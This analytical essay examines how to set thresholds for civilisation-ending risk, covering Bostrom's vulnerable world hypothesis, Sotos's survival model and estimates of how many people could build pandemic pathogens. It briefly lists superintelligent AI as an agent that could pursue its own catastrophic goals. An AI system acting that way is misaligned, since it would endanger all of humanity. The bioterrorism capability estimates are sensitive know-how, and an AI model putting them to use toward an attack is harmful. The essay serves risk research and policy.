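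Aum aimed for less than extinction, because Asahara told his followers that they would survive. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) says that anyone who deliberately causes extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. This excludes most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and keep living in it. Those who remain belong to what Bostrom later called the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

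Torres's five types of dangerous agent include ecoterrorists and superintelligent AI, which counts as an agent because it could pursue its own goals. Torres is especially worried about "idiosyncratic actors", people with private grievances like those of the two teenagers behind the 1999 Columbine school massacre, because this may be the most numerous type. Torres also thinks that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. A threshold that counts only people with murderous aims would miss those who might cause one by accident.

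### Attack, sabotage and side effects

A group with the motive would still need a way to do it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish three. The most obvious is what they call an existential attack. Of the weapons that existed when they wrote, they thought only biological ones were even plausibly within a terrorist group's power to make and use directly on this scale, because organisms can spread on their own. A group could not get enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity. It could try to trick or provoke states into using theirs, but that would work only if leaders reacted in a particular way at a moment of high tension. Superintelligent AI and self-replicating nanorobots might offer other means, but neither existed, so Kallenborn and Ackerman put the immediate risk from both at zero.

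A group could also sabotage the measures that protect humanity from another danger, an act known as an existential spoiler. For example, if a large asteroid were heading for Earth, a sympathiser inside NASA could wreck the mission to deflect it. The saboteur need not harm anyone directly, and may not even want a catastrophe. Radical environmentalists, for instance, might disrupt a project to cool the climate because they feared its effects on nature. Such sabotage would often take no more than ordinary terrorist skills, but it would succeed only if the danger was close and there was no time to try again.

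Systemic harm is an unintended side effect of ordinary terrorism. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a limited biological attack after which governments restrict research so severely that scientists lack the tools to fight a later natural pandemic. A large attack might instead draw money and attention away from other dangers, as they say happened in the United States after 2001. It might also provoke a government into removing the safeguards on a powerful AI system to hunt the attackers.

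The three pathways therefore share no minimum level of ability. A crude assassination could lead to catastrophe if it happened to start a war between great powers, but a group that wanted to rely less on luck would need far more skill and resources. A threshold based only on what a group can do will not cover cases like the assassination.

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance that terrorists will end humanity or bring down civilisation "extremely low" in the near to medium term. A direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state support, and the other pathways depend on rare circumstances. They call their comparison of the pathways preliminary. Nobody would be left to study a successful attempt, so they rely on failed ones such as Aum's, which may differ from one that would succeed. They give no figure for the risk,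 so it is hard to tell whether it has risen since 2023. They name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably, and advise governments to monitor who can get the technology and expertise such an attack would need.

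## Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment: a threshold set by ease and destructiveness together

Scarce material has so far kept terrorists from building atomic bombs, and lack of skill helped to stop Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened without such obstacles. He pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

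### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines the same history with one fact changed, so that setting off a nuclear explosion takes only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, instead of kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

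In this version Szilard sees the danger but can't contain it. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing but doesn't say why, few will agree, and if he explains, more people will know the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the ban is for, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently, and before long any inventive science student could make it too.

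The government might try to remove the ingredients instead. It could not do without metal, and if it confiscated window panes and batteries, some people would hide theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, attackers destroy many cities, people flee other cities, and the authorities enforce a ban on the materials with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too damaged for anyone to assemble another bomb. Survivors would remember the method, so the danger would return as soon as they could make glass and electricity again.

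The story is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), by Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The first bombs were expensive because of other requirements, which nobody could have known about before the 1930s.

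Nielsen argues that random natural processes have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas a person who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones. The same reply applies to the objection that if a nuclear explosion were so easy to cause, one would have happened by chance long ago.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

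Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. His more exact version is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, because no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Third, people have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few,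 the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition would take drastic changes, such as far more surveillance or a world government, and he set the threshold by asking how bad the alternative must be to outweigh reasonable objections to them. He thinks that even people who are deeply suspicious of state surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, so the threshold did not need to be as high as extinction. It is still well above anything in modern history. As a share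 of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression is thought to have cut world GDP by 15 per cent at most, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

Where to set the bar is therefore partly a political judgement. Someone who cared more about privacy, or feared world government more, could reasonably set it higher, which would move the threshold even if technology stayed the same.

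Bostrom also describes an existential version of the hypothesis, in which some level of technology leads by default to extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Easy nuclear weapons might not meet this standard, because the civil wars in his pessimistic scenario end when the survivors can no longer build bombs, and many people might still be alive by then. But if every later attempt to rebuild ended the same way, the loss of potential could be permanent even though humanity survived.

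Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into types, and easy nuclear weapons are the model for Type-1. In the other types, powerful states have strong incentives to use devastating weapons (Type-2a), many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation (Type-2b), or a new technology causes devastation by accident (Type-0).

### A line on two axes

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more harm a single incident does, the harder the technology can be to use and still create this vulnerability.

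Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios in which a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", the team produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability because the great majority of cities could escape, although an organisation with the resources of Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the team produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. This is a Type-1 vulnerability, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

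Some invented figures illustrate how far apart the scenarios are. If a hundred such teams succeeded with nuclear weapons every year, and each bomb killed 50,000 people, five million people would die each year. At that rate, it would take about 246 years to kill 15 per cent of today's population. If only two teams a year attempted the biological attack, each with a one-in-five chance of success, there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one success within five years.

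A measure of ease alone, such as Yudkowsky's minimum IQ needed to destroy the world, the number of conspirators, or the team's budget and training, would give the two scenarios the same score. A measure of destructiveness alone also fails. A large nuclear arsenal can devastate civilisation, but it is not a Type-1 vulnerability as long as only states can build one.

Bostrom's threshold also differs from most attempts at a definition in that it counts the combined damage many people could do, rather than the damage one group could do. A Type-1 vulnerability can exist even when no single group could come close to devastating civilisation, because hundreds of people might each destroy a city without needing to coordinate or even know about one another.

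The trade-off can be put in numbers. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 15 per cent is 1.23 billion deaths. Let *d* be the number of people each incident kills and *w* the fraction of capable people who act, and assume that each of them acts once and succeeds. The number of capable people needed for devastation is then

C = 1.23 billion / (w × d)

If one capable person in a million acts, the line looks like this:

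| Deaths per incident | Incidents needed | Capable people needed | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 8,200 | 8.2 billion | Everyone |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 1.23 billion | About one in 7 |
| 10 million | 123 | 123 million | About one in 67 |
| 100 million | About 12 | 12.3 million | About one in 670 |
| 1.23 billion | 1 | 1 million | One in 8,200 |

A technology that kills a million people at a time crosses the threshold only if more than a billion people can use it, so it must be about as easy to use as an ordinary household device. One that kills 1.23 billion crosses the threshold when a million people can use it, and that could be the number of people in a single profession.

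The top row shows the fewest deaths per incident that could reach the bar. Below 150,000, even a weapon that everyone alive could make would fall short, because too few people would be willing to use it. The arithmetic is crude at this end. It leaves out flight from the cities, which would reduce the toll of later attacks, and the collapse of trade, which might meet the economic half of Bostrom's definition long before the death toll reached 15 per cent.

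### How many people would do it

The threshold depends on what fraction of people would be willing to cause mass destruction, and nobody has measured that fraction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it whatever the punishment. He reasons that human character varies so much that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people will choose it. Their motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. He points to hackers who have disabled city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

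*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a 2022 forum post, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom could agree, since one person is enough for the most destructive technologies. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) answers a similar objection by pointing to the long history of people who tried to bring about the apocalypse. Most were not especially competent, and he worries that an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, would supply the competence they lacked. But this history does not show what fraction of people would try, since there would be a few alarming examples whether it was one in a million or one in a billion.

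Bostrom argues that the size of the residual matters less than one might expect. If a technology would let an average person kill at least a million people, he treats death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. The number of willing people needed for devastation could then lie anywhere across several powers of ten, with each power about equally likely. Halving the residual would matter only for technologies in a narrow band of that range, and he estimates it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. If the range covers four powers of ten, the band makes up log₁₀ 2 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent, of the range.

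This works for a factor of two, but the uncertainty about the residual is much larger. If the willing fraction is one in a billion rather than one in a million, three of those four powers of ten could drop out, and the estimated risk might fall by three-quarters. The eight people in the world who would then be willing could still devastate civilisation with a sufficiently deadly pathogen, but not with bombs that each destroy one city.

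The formula also assumes that people who gain the capability are as likely to misuse it as anyone else. Early on they may be a small group, such as scientists in one kind of laboratory, and Bostrom thinks closer screening of applicants could make a real difference at that stage. Once the technology became easy enough for the average person, screening would no longer help.

Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, objects to treating the residual as a fixed stock of people. He suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant part of it, by drawing some people into a cult of death and leaving others with a hatred of humanity. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, governments could shrink the residual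 by resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers. A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković calls for research into how such deradicalisation would work. His more general point, that the residual is not fixed, needs less support, because the way societies treat people probably affects how many of them want to destroy civilisation.

A smaller difficulty is that Bostrom gives no probability or time period for "extremely likely". In the bottom row of the table, a million capable people and a willing fraction of one in a million give an average of one attacker. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one attacker is only 63 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent takes about three million capable people, and 99 per cent takes about 4.6 million. For a weapon that kills a million at a time, the chance of reaching 1,230 attackers rises from about even to 95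 per cent with only 5 per cent more capable people, because the number of attackers varies proportionally less when its average is large. Any reasonable meaning of "extremely likely" therefore moves the threshold by a factor of five at most, while the unknown willing fraction could move it by a factor of a thousand.

### What depends on the rest of the world

A technology that crosses the threshold can later drop back below it. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy method and ends when society can affordably prevent unacceptable damage or when people lose the ability to use the method. If no protective technology is possible and the method is never forgotten, the vulnerability is permanent.

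Nielsen first thought that whether a "recipe for ruin" exists, meaning a cheap and simple way to cause a world-changing catastrophe, depended only on physics and on how advanced a civilisation's technology was. He came to think that it also depends on accidents of history. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic, for instance, depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. Fire is far less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes, though this protection is expensive. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States spent more than 300 billion dollars on fire safety in 2014.

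The number of deaths per incident therefore depends partly on other people's defences, so estimating it requires forecasting them. This makes the threshold hard to set in advance, but it is also a reason for hope, because governments can improve those defences. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but warns that this would not be enough where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

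Biology may be such a case. According to one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that relying on defensive technology may be hopeless if some future technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. Nielsen adds that people often discover threats through technology faster than institutions can defend against them.

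Nielsen proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, and sees a continuum of positions between the two. His hypothesis is that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He took this for granted for most of his life, as he thinks many technology enthusiasts still do. He thinks it was a reasonable assumption when even medium-sized destruction was very difficult, but the last hundred years of science have made him doubt it.

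Nielsen also offers an example of a world that is vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. An inhabited planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. If someone made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the sand would catch fire and the flames might spread across the planet. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they learned the chemistry, after which anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, not detailed calculations, but the example still supports his point that a world may have a long record of safety only because nobody has yet understood the danger.

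Nobody can test either hypothesis in the ordinary way. Inventing a cheap technology that wiped everyone out would refute the friendly view, but would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable. Nielsen thinks people rely on intuitions from their own fields, and that physicists and biologists, who have often seen simple rules produce surprising results, believe in hidden dangers more readily than most people. One commenter on *ASI existential risk* doubted that any plausible physical technology could become a recipe for ruin, apart from biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology. If so, the urn may hold very few black balls, but drawing one would still be enough to destroy civilisation.

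By 2026 Nielsen had come to prefer asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900, he writes, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He judges that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. His question fits Bostrom's two axes better than a hypothesis that is either true or false, but his assessments for the three dates are judgements rather than measurements.

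### Hanson's request for data

Bostrom had released a version of the paper in 2018, when many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

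Bostrom quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then his colleague at Oxford, who had plotted an index of the theoretical killing power of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

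This is good evidence against a steady trend, such as the one in Yudkowsky's joke, but it bears less on Bostrom's hypothesis. A black ball could arrive without a rise beforehand, as it would have in Szilard's altered 1933, and an index of existing weapons can't include a pathogen that nobody has made. But because the hypothesis is compatible with a flat record, it doesn't help us judge whether the danger is near. Hanson's complaint is fair against anyone who uses the thought experiment as evidence that the world is becoming more vulnerable, which Bostrom's paper does not try to prove.

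Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason poorly about policy when they focus on extreme and very unlikely scenarios. One could imagine equally extreme scenarios in which stronger government caused the disaster, and he saw no good way to weigh the two kinds of scenario against each other.

To address the lack of warning, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone develops them and marking the dangerous ones, so that researchers could steer away from them. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car. This makes the project look easier than it is, because the car has already been designed and built. Ćirković admits that a full map is far off, but he puts the burden of proof on those who say it is impossible.

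### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom considers several ways to deal with a Type-1 vulnerability and finds most of them inadequate. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret, and deterrence fails because the people willing to cause mass destruction do not fear punishment. He concludes that coping with such vulnerabilities in general would require surveillance close enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

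To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He gives the collar a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, which in total is less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, 820,000 innocent people would be in prison.

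Bostrom sets out the dangers of such a system, including despotism, forced conformity and a world government that nobody could remove, and he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh them. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) treat Bostrom's argument as the most dramatic sign so far of what happens when people apply the logic of security uncritically. Ćirković thinks they have partly misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures increase only with the size of the threat, but he also worries that surveillance could produce a creeping totalitarianism that radicalises more people and so enlarges the residual it was meant to control. In the formula, *w* would rise while the police tried to reduce the number of successful attackers.

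Nielsen calls for research on whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks and still protect liberty at least as well as today's institutions do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of having AI systems do the monitoring and then wiping their memories. Nobody has shown that such a system would work on the scale Bostrom has in mind. Bostrom warns that the first attack could come within hours or days of a discovery, while the system would take many years to build. Governments would therefore have to start building it without knowing how close the world was to the threshold.

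## Sotos's model: counting the people who could end civilisation

Bostrom's threshold depends on how many people could use a technology and what fraction of them would, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long a civilisation would last after crossing it. The physician John Sotos offered a way to calculate this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). His model has two parameters: E, the number of actors who hold the means to end civilisation, and P, each actor's chance of using them in a given year.

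Sotos wrote the paper for an astrobiology journal, and its original question was about aliens. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy we might hear from, and one of its terms, L, is how long such a civilisation lasts. Sotos therefore counts a civilisation as ended when it loses so much technology that it can no longer communicate between the stars. This is a lower bar than extinction, since billions of people might survive such a collapse.

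### From two numbers to a survival time

If one actor has a yearly chance P of ending civilisation, the chance of getting through the year is 1 − P. With E actors who decide independently, civilisation survives only if every one of them holds back, which has probability (1 − P)^E. Over y years the chance of survival is

S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives

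y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small. Even at P = 0.1, the error is about 5 per cent.

Survival time depends only on the product of E and P, so a tenfold rise in the number of holders, E, shortens it as much as a tenfold rise in P. With a P of one in a million, median survival time is 231 years for 3,000 holders and 23 years for 30,000.

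If the product stays constant, civilisations die out the way radioactive atoms decay, with the median lifespan as their half-life. After 80 half-lives, only one in 2⁸⁰ would be left, or roughly one in 10²⁴. Sotos suggests that this could explain why we have found no aliens, if every civilisation develops advanced biotechnology before it can spread to other stars. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for an obstacle that stops nearly every civilisation.

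The mathematician Joshua Cooper had described a similar scenario six years earlier in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species able to build rockets would almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetics, and that some individual would then design a pathogen to kill everyone.

### Who belongs in the count

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, estimated E using PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. About 180,000 people had written five or more papers between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. Sotos used this group to represent everyone with sophisticated knowledge of genetics, and assumed that such people could create, or at least copy, a plague that would end civilisation. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation this way, its median survival time would be 3.8 years.

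Sotos thought one in a million was probably too low. The 2019 paper nevertheless predicts a median of decades to centuries, using what it calls optimistic values for human behaviour. With 180,000 holders, the median would be a century only if P were about one in 26 million.

Sotos defines E much more strictly than this count does, as only those molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation. Nobody has shown that even one of the 180,000 knows how. An author's five papers on genetic techniques might be about sequencing wheat or diagnosing an inherited disease. Many senior authors direct other people's experiments and have not done their own for years, while the technicians who do the work may never have published. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist had graduate training in virology and still could not make a working weapon. An author who could design a suitable organism would also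 have to make and release it. The three physicists at Livermore had a design for a bomb but no plutonium.

There is no known example from governments either. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to develop or use a biological weapon that threatened humanity's existence. Such a weapon may still be possible, but without an example nobody knows what skills its makers would need.

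Sotos considers the objection that knowledge is useless without money for staff and equipment, and recalculates E as the number of people and families who could pay. About two dozen had 50 billion dollars, which is more than the US National Institutes of Health spent in 2020. Another count found 228 with at least 10 billion, and 2,755 had at least 1 billion. At a P of one in a million, 2,755 holders give a median of 251 years, and two dozen give nearly 29,000. The result therefore depends on what a plague would cost. Sotos's only direct support for a figure is one molecular geneticist's opinion, from 2014, that 1 billion dollars would be enough to kill 95 per cent of humanity.

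Sotos used the model to argue that superintelligence deserves less attention than biotechnology. If 3,000 people could already end civilisation, adding a superintelligent machine as dangerous as one of them would shorten the median by 28 days. If 30,000 people could, the machine would shorten it by less than seven hours. Sotos was more worried about narrow software that gave ordinary users an expert's knowledge of biology, because it could add thousands of people to E.

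The argument works only if E is already large. Suppose nobody can yet end civilisation, and someone builds a machine with a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, a value that Sotos calls generous. Civilisation's median lifespan would then fall from unlimited to thirteen and a half years.

### How many people have the skills

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, has twice estimated how many people could assemble a virus from its published genetic sequence. He gave the earlier estimate in testimony to the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021). More than two million people had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. Esvelt assumed that one in twenty had some training in growing mammalian cells and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough to do the work, which leaves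 just over 5,000 people.

A year later, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) put the number at "perhaps 30,000". The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years, and at least three times as many scientists in related fields worked with viruses, for a total of about 10,000. Esvelt tripled this because the country trains about a third of the world's scientists in these fields. The second estimate is six times the first. Assuming one in eight instead of one in twenty at both stages of the first calculation would have been enough to raise its result to about 31,000.

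Neither number can be used as E in Sotos's model, because Esvelt believed in both years that nobody had a credible pandemic weapon. A skilled person could have assembled a virus but would not have known which one to choose, since nobody had identified one that was likely to cause a new pandemic.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, also counted people without doctorates. Righetti assumed that about 20 per cent of the world's 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates and enough money could do the laboratory work for a known virus, as could 1 per cent of 20 million science and engineering graduates and 0.1 per cent of 200 million other people. On those assumptions, more than nine in ten of the people who could do the work have no doctorate in biology. After excluding those whom suppliers' checks, the police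 or practical problems would stop, Righetti estimated that 89,000 people were capable, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000.

The last column of the table shows the median survival time if everyone in each count could end civilisation and P were one in a million.

| Source | Number of people | What they have | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos | 180,000 | Five or more papers on genetic techniques | 3.8 years |
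| Righetti | 89,000 | Ability to make a known virus despite practical obstacles | 8 years |
| Esvelt, 2022 | 30,000 | A doctorate and the skill to assemble some viruses | 23 years |
| Esvelt, 2021 | 5,000 | A doctorate and the skill to assemble most known viruses | 139 years |
| Sotos | 2,755 | At least 1 billion dollars | 251 years |
| Esvelt, both years | 0 | A virus credibly known to be able to start a new pandemic | No limit |

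Even the zero in the last row counts people who could start a pandemic, which might not end civilisation. COVID-19 killed millions without doing so, although Esvelt thinks several pandemics released together could threaten civilisation's stability.

Righetti also replaced P with separate estimates of how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Each year, about 0.3 in a million of the laboratory biologists and between 0.01 and 0.03 in a million of everyone else would make a serious attempt. About one successful release in five would cause an epidemic that killed at least 10,000 people. The resulting yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent. Sotos's figures imply a chance of about 16 per cent a year that civilisation will end. That is more than a hundred times higher, for a far worse outcome, although Sotos's E is only about twice Righetti's.

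Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimate was 0.1 per cent. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they started from the same model and evidence, and Righetti gives a low rating to the evidence on how many people would try. The report also estimates that if AI could both teach laboratory skills and help to plan an attack, the number of capable people would rise to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1 per cent, unless governments and companies took precautions.

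### Long chains and hard steps

A head count treats capability as something that people either have or lack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, instead modelled a biological release as a chain of independent steps, all of which an actor must complete. Their model has a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones. The chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so the weakest actors nearly always fail and the strongest nearly always succeed. If a release happens, a powerful actor is the most likely source, despite the greater number of weak ones. But if the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

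In an invented example, one state and 100,000 amateurs all try, and the state passes each step 90 per cent of the time while each amateur passes each step 10 per cent of the time. With six steps, the state has a 53 per cent chance of success, and the amateurs can expect 0.1 successes between them. Cutting the steps to four raises the state's chance to 66 per cent and the amateurs' expected successes to ten. A new tool that did two of the steps for its users could therefore raise E greatly, even if nobody learned any more biology.

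When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world is vastly harder than any other step. Spread depends mainly on the hosts and their surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the organism's genes. COVID-19 became a pandemic largely because people without symptoms could pass on the virus, but none of the virus's 25 genes accounts for this by itself.

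Montague estimates, by reasoning about what such testing would involve, that it is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier steps. If so, only a well-funded programme that meant to do harm could manage it, E would be very small, and intelligence agencies would do better to look for a few large programmes than to restrict thousands of biologists. Montague presents this as overturning Sandberg and Nelson's view that weak actors are the main danger. In their abstract, however, Sandberg and Nelson limit that claim to short chains of steps, and they also expect the hardest step to matter most.

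Esvelt agrees that testing is a major barrier and compares the key experiments to nuclear tests. He fears that well-meaning scientists will remove this barrier for everyone else by searching for animal viruses that could start a pandemic and publishing what they find. The number of people with access to a pandemic weapon could jump from zero to thousands on the day they published a convincing result. Montague has less faith in laboratory tests, because caged animals are a poor guide to how a disease spreads among people. If so, a published list of dangerous viruses would include many that could not cause a pandemic, and an attacker would have no easy way to tell which.

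### Turning the model into a threshold

Sotos's formula gives a survival time once someone supplies E and P. It can also be turned round to show how many holders a civilisation could tolerate. If r is the highest acceptable risk over T years, the limit is

E = −ln(1 − r) / (P × T)

For a 1 per cent risk over a century, this is about 0.0001 divided by P.

| Yearly chance that a holder acts (P) | Holders for a 1 per cent risk over a century | Holders for a 50 per cent risk over a century |
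|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 100 | 6,900 |
| One in 10 million | 1,000 | 69,000 |
| One in 100 million | 10,000 | 690,000 |
| One in a billion | 100,000 | 6.9 million |

This threshold is unusually clear because it specifies the harm, the risk and the period, and gives a number of people that someone could in principle count. But that number depends almost entirely on P. If P is one in a million, Esvelt's 5,000 skilled people would be fifty times the number allowed by the 1 per cent limit, assuming they could all end civilisation. If P is one in a billion, Righetti's 89,000 would be just below the number allowed. The estimates of skilled people differ by a factor of 36, whereas P could plausibly be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A government could therefore spend years improving its count of biologists and still not know whether the world had crossed the threshold.

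One in a million can be a share of people or a chance per year, and the two are easy to confuse. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could. Sotos's P is a chance per person per year, so a P of one in a million comes to one person in 25,000 over a 40-year career. If only one holder in a million ever acted, and did so once in 40 years, P would be one in 40 million, and the median for 180,000 holders would be 154 years instead of 3.8.

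### What the formula assumes

In the model, anyone who uses the means ends civilisation. Real attackers often fail, as Aum did repeatedly. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, civilisation's median survival time with 180,000 people holding the means would rise from 3.8 years to 385. Failures could also make later attempts harder, since governments would probably respond to the first one they recognised.

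Holders also influence one another, but the formula treats them as independent. Suppose the 180,000 worked in teams of ten and nobody could act alone. If each of the 18,000 teams had the P that Sotos gives to one person, the median would be 39 years. A team's P would probably be lower, because the plotter would have to persuade nine colleagues. Influence can also spread the wish to attack, through imitation or an apocalyptic movement that recruits several scientists at once. This would raise the risk if it added attackers. If it only clustered the same number of attacks, it would lengthen the median, because civilisation can end only once and the gaps between clusters would be longer.

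The assumption that E and P stay constant may matter most. Esvelt cites evidence that a typical advance from a leading biology laboratory takes a year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students. If E started at 3,000 and doubled every ten years, with P at one in a million, the median would be 41 years, compared with 231 if E stayed at 3,000.

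A steady fall has an equally large effect. If better defences or closer supervision halved the product of E and P every ten years from the same starting point, the total risk over all future time would be only about 4 per cent. Sotos's explanation for the silence of the galaxy therefore requires that hardly any civilisation manages such a decline.

### Unequal actors and an unknown P

Sotos gives every holder the same P, although people differ. When we know how they differ, unequal values of P give a lower chance of survival than equal values with the same average. If two actors each have a 25 per cent chance of ending civilisation this year, the chance of survival is 56 per cent. If one has a 50 per cent chance and the other is harmless, the average is the same but the chance of survival falls to 50 per cent.

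With chances as small as one in a million, the effect almost disappears. Sotos shows that as long as nobody's P is above about 0.1, only the sum of everyone's P matters, so one person who is three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three people. A few very dangerous people can account for most of that sum. If one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent chance of acting each year, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2, and watching that one person would reduce the risk more than watching all the others.

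Uncertainty about a P that everyone shares has the opposite effect. With 180,000 holders and a P of exactly one in a million, the chance of surviving ten years is about 17 per cent. If P is instead equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of survival rises to 51 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that P is zero, in which case survival is certain. If P is two in a million, the chance of survival is under 3 per cent.

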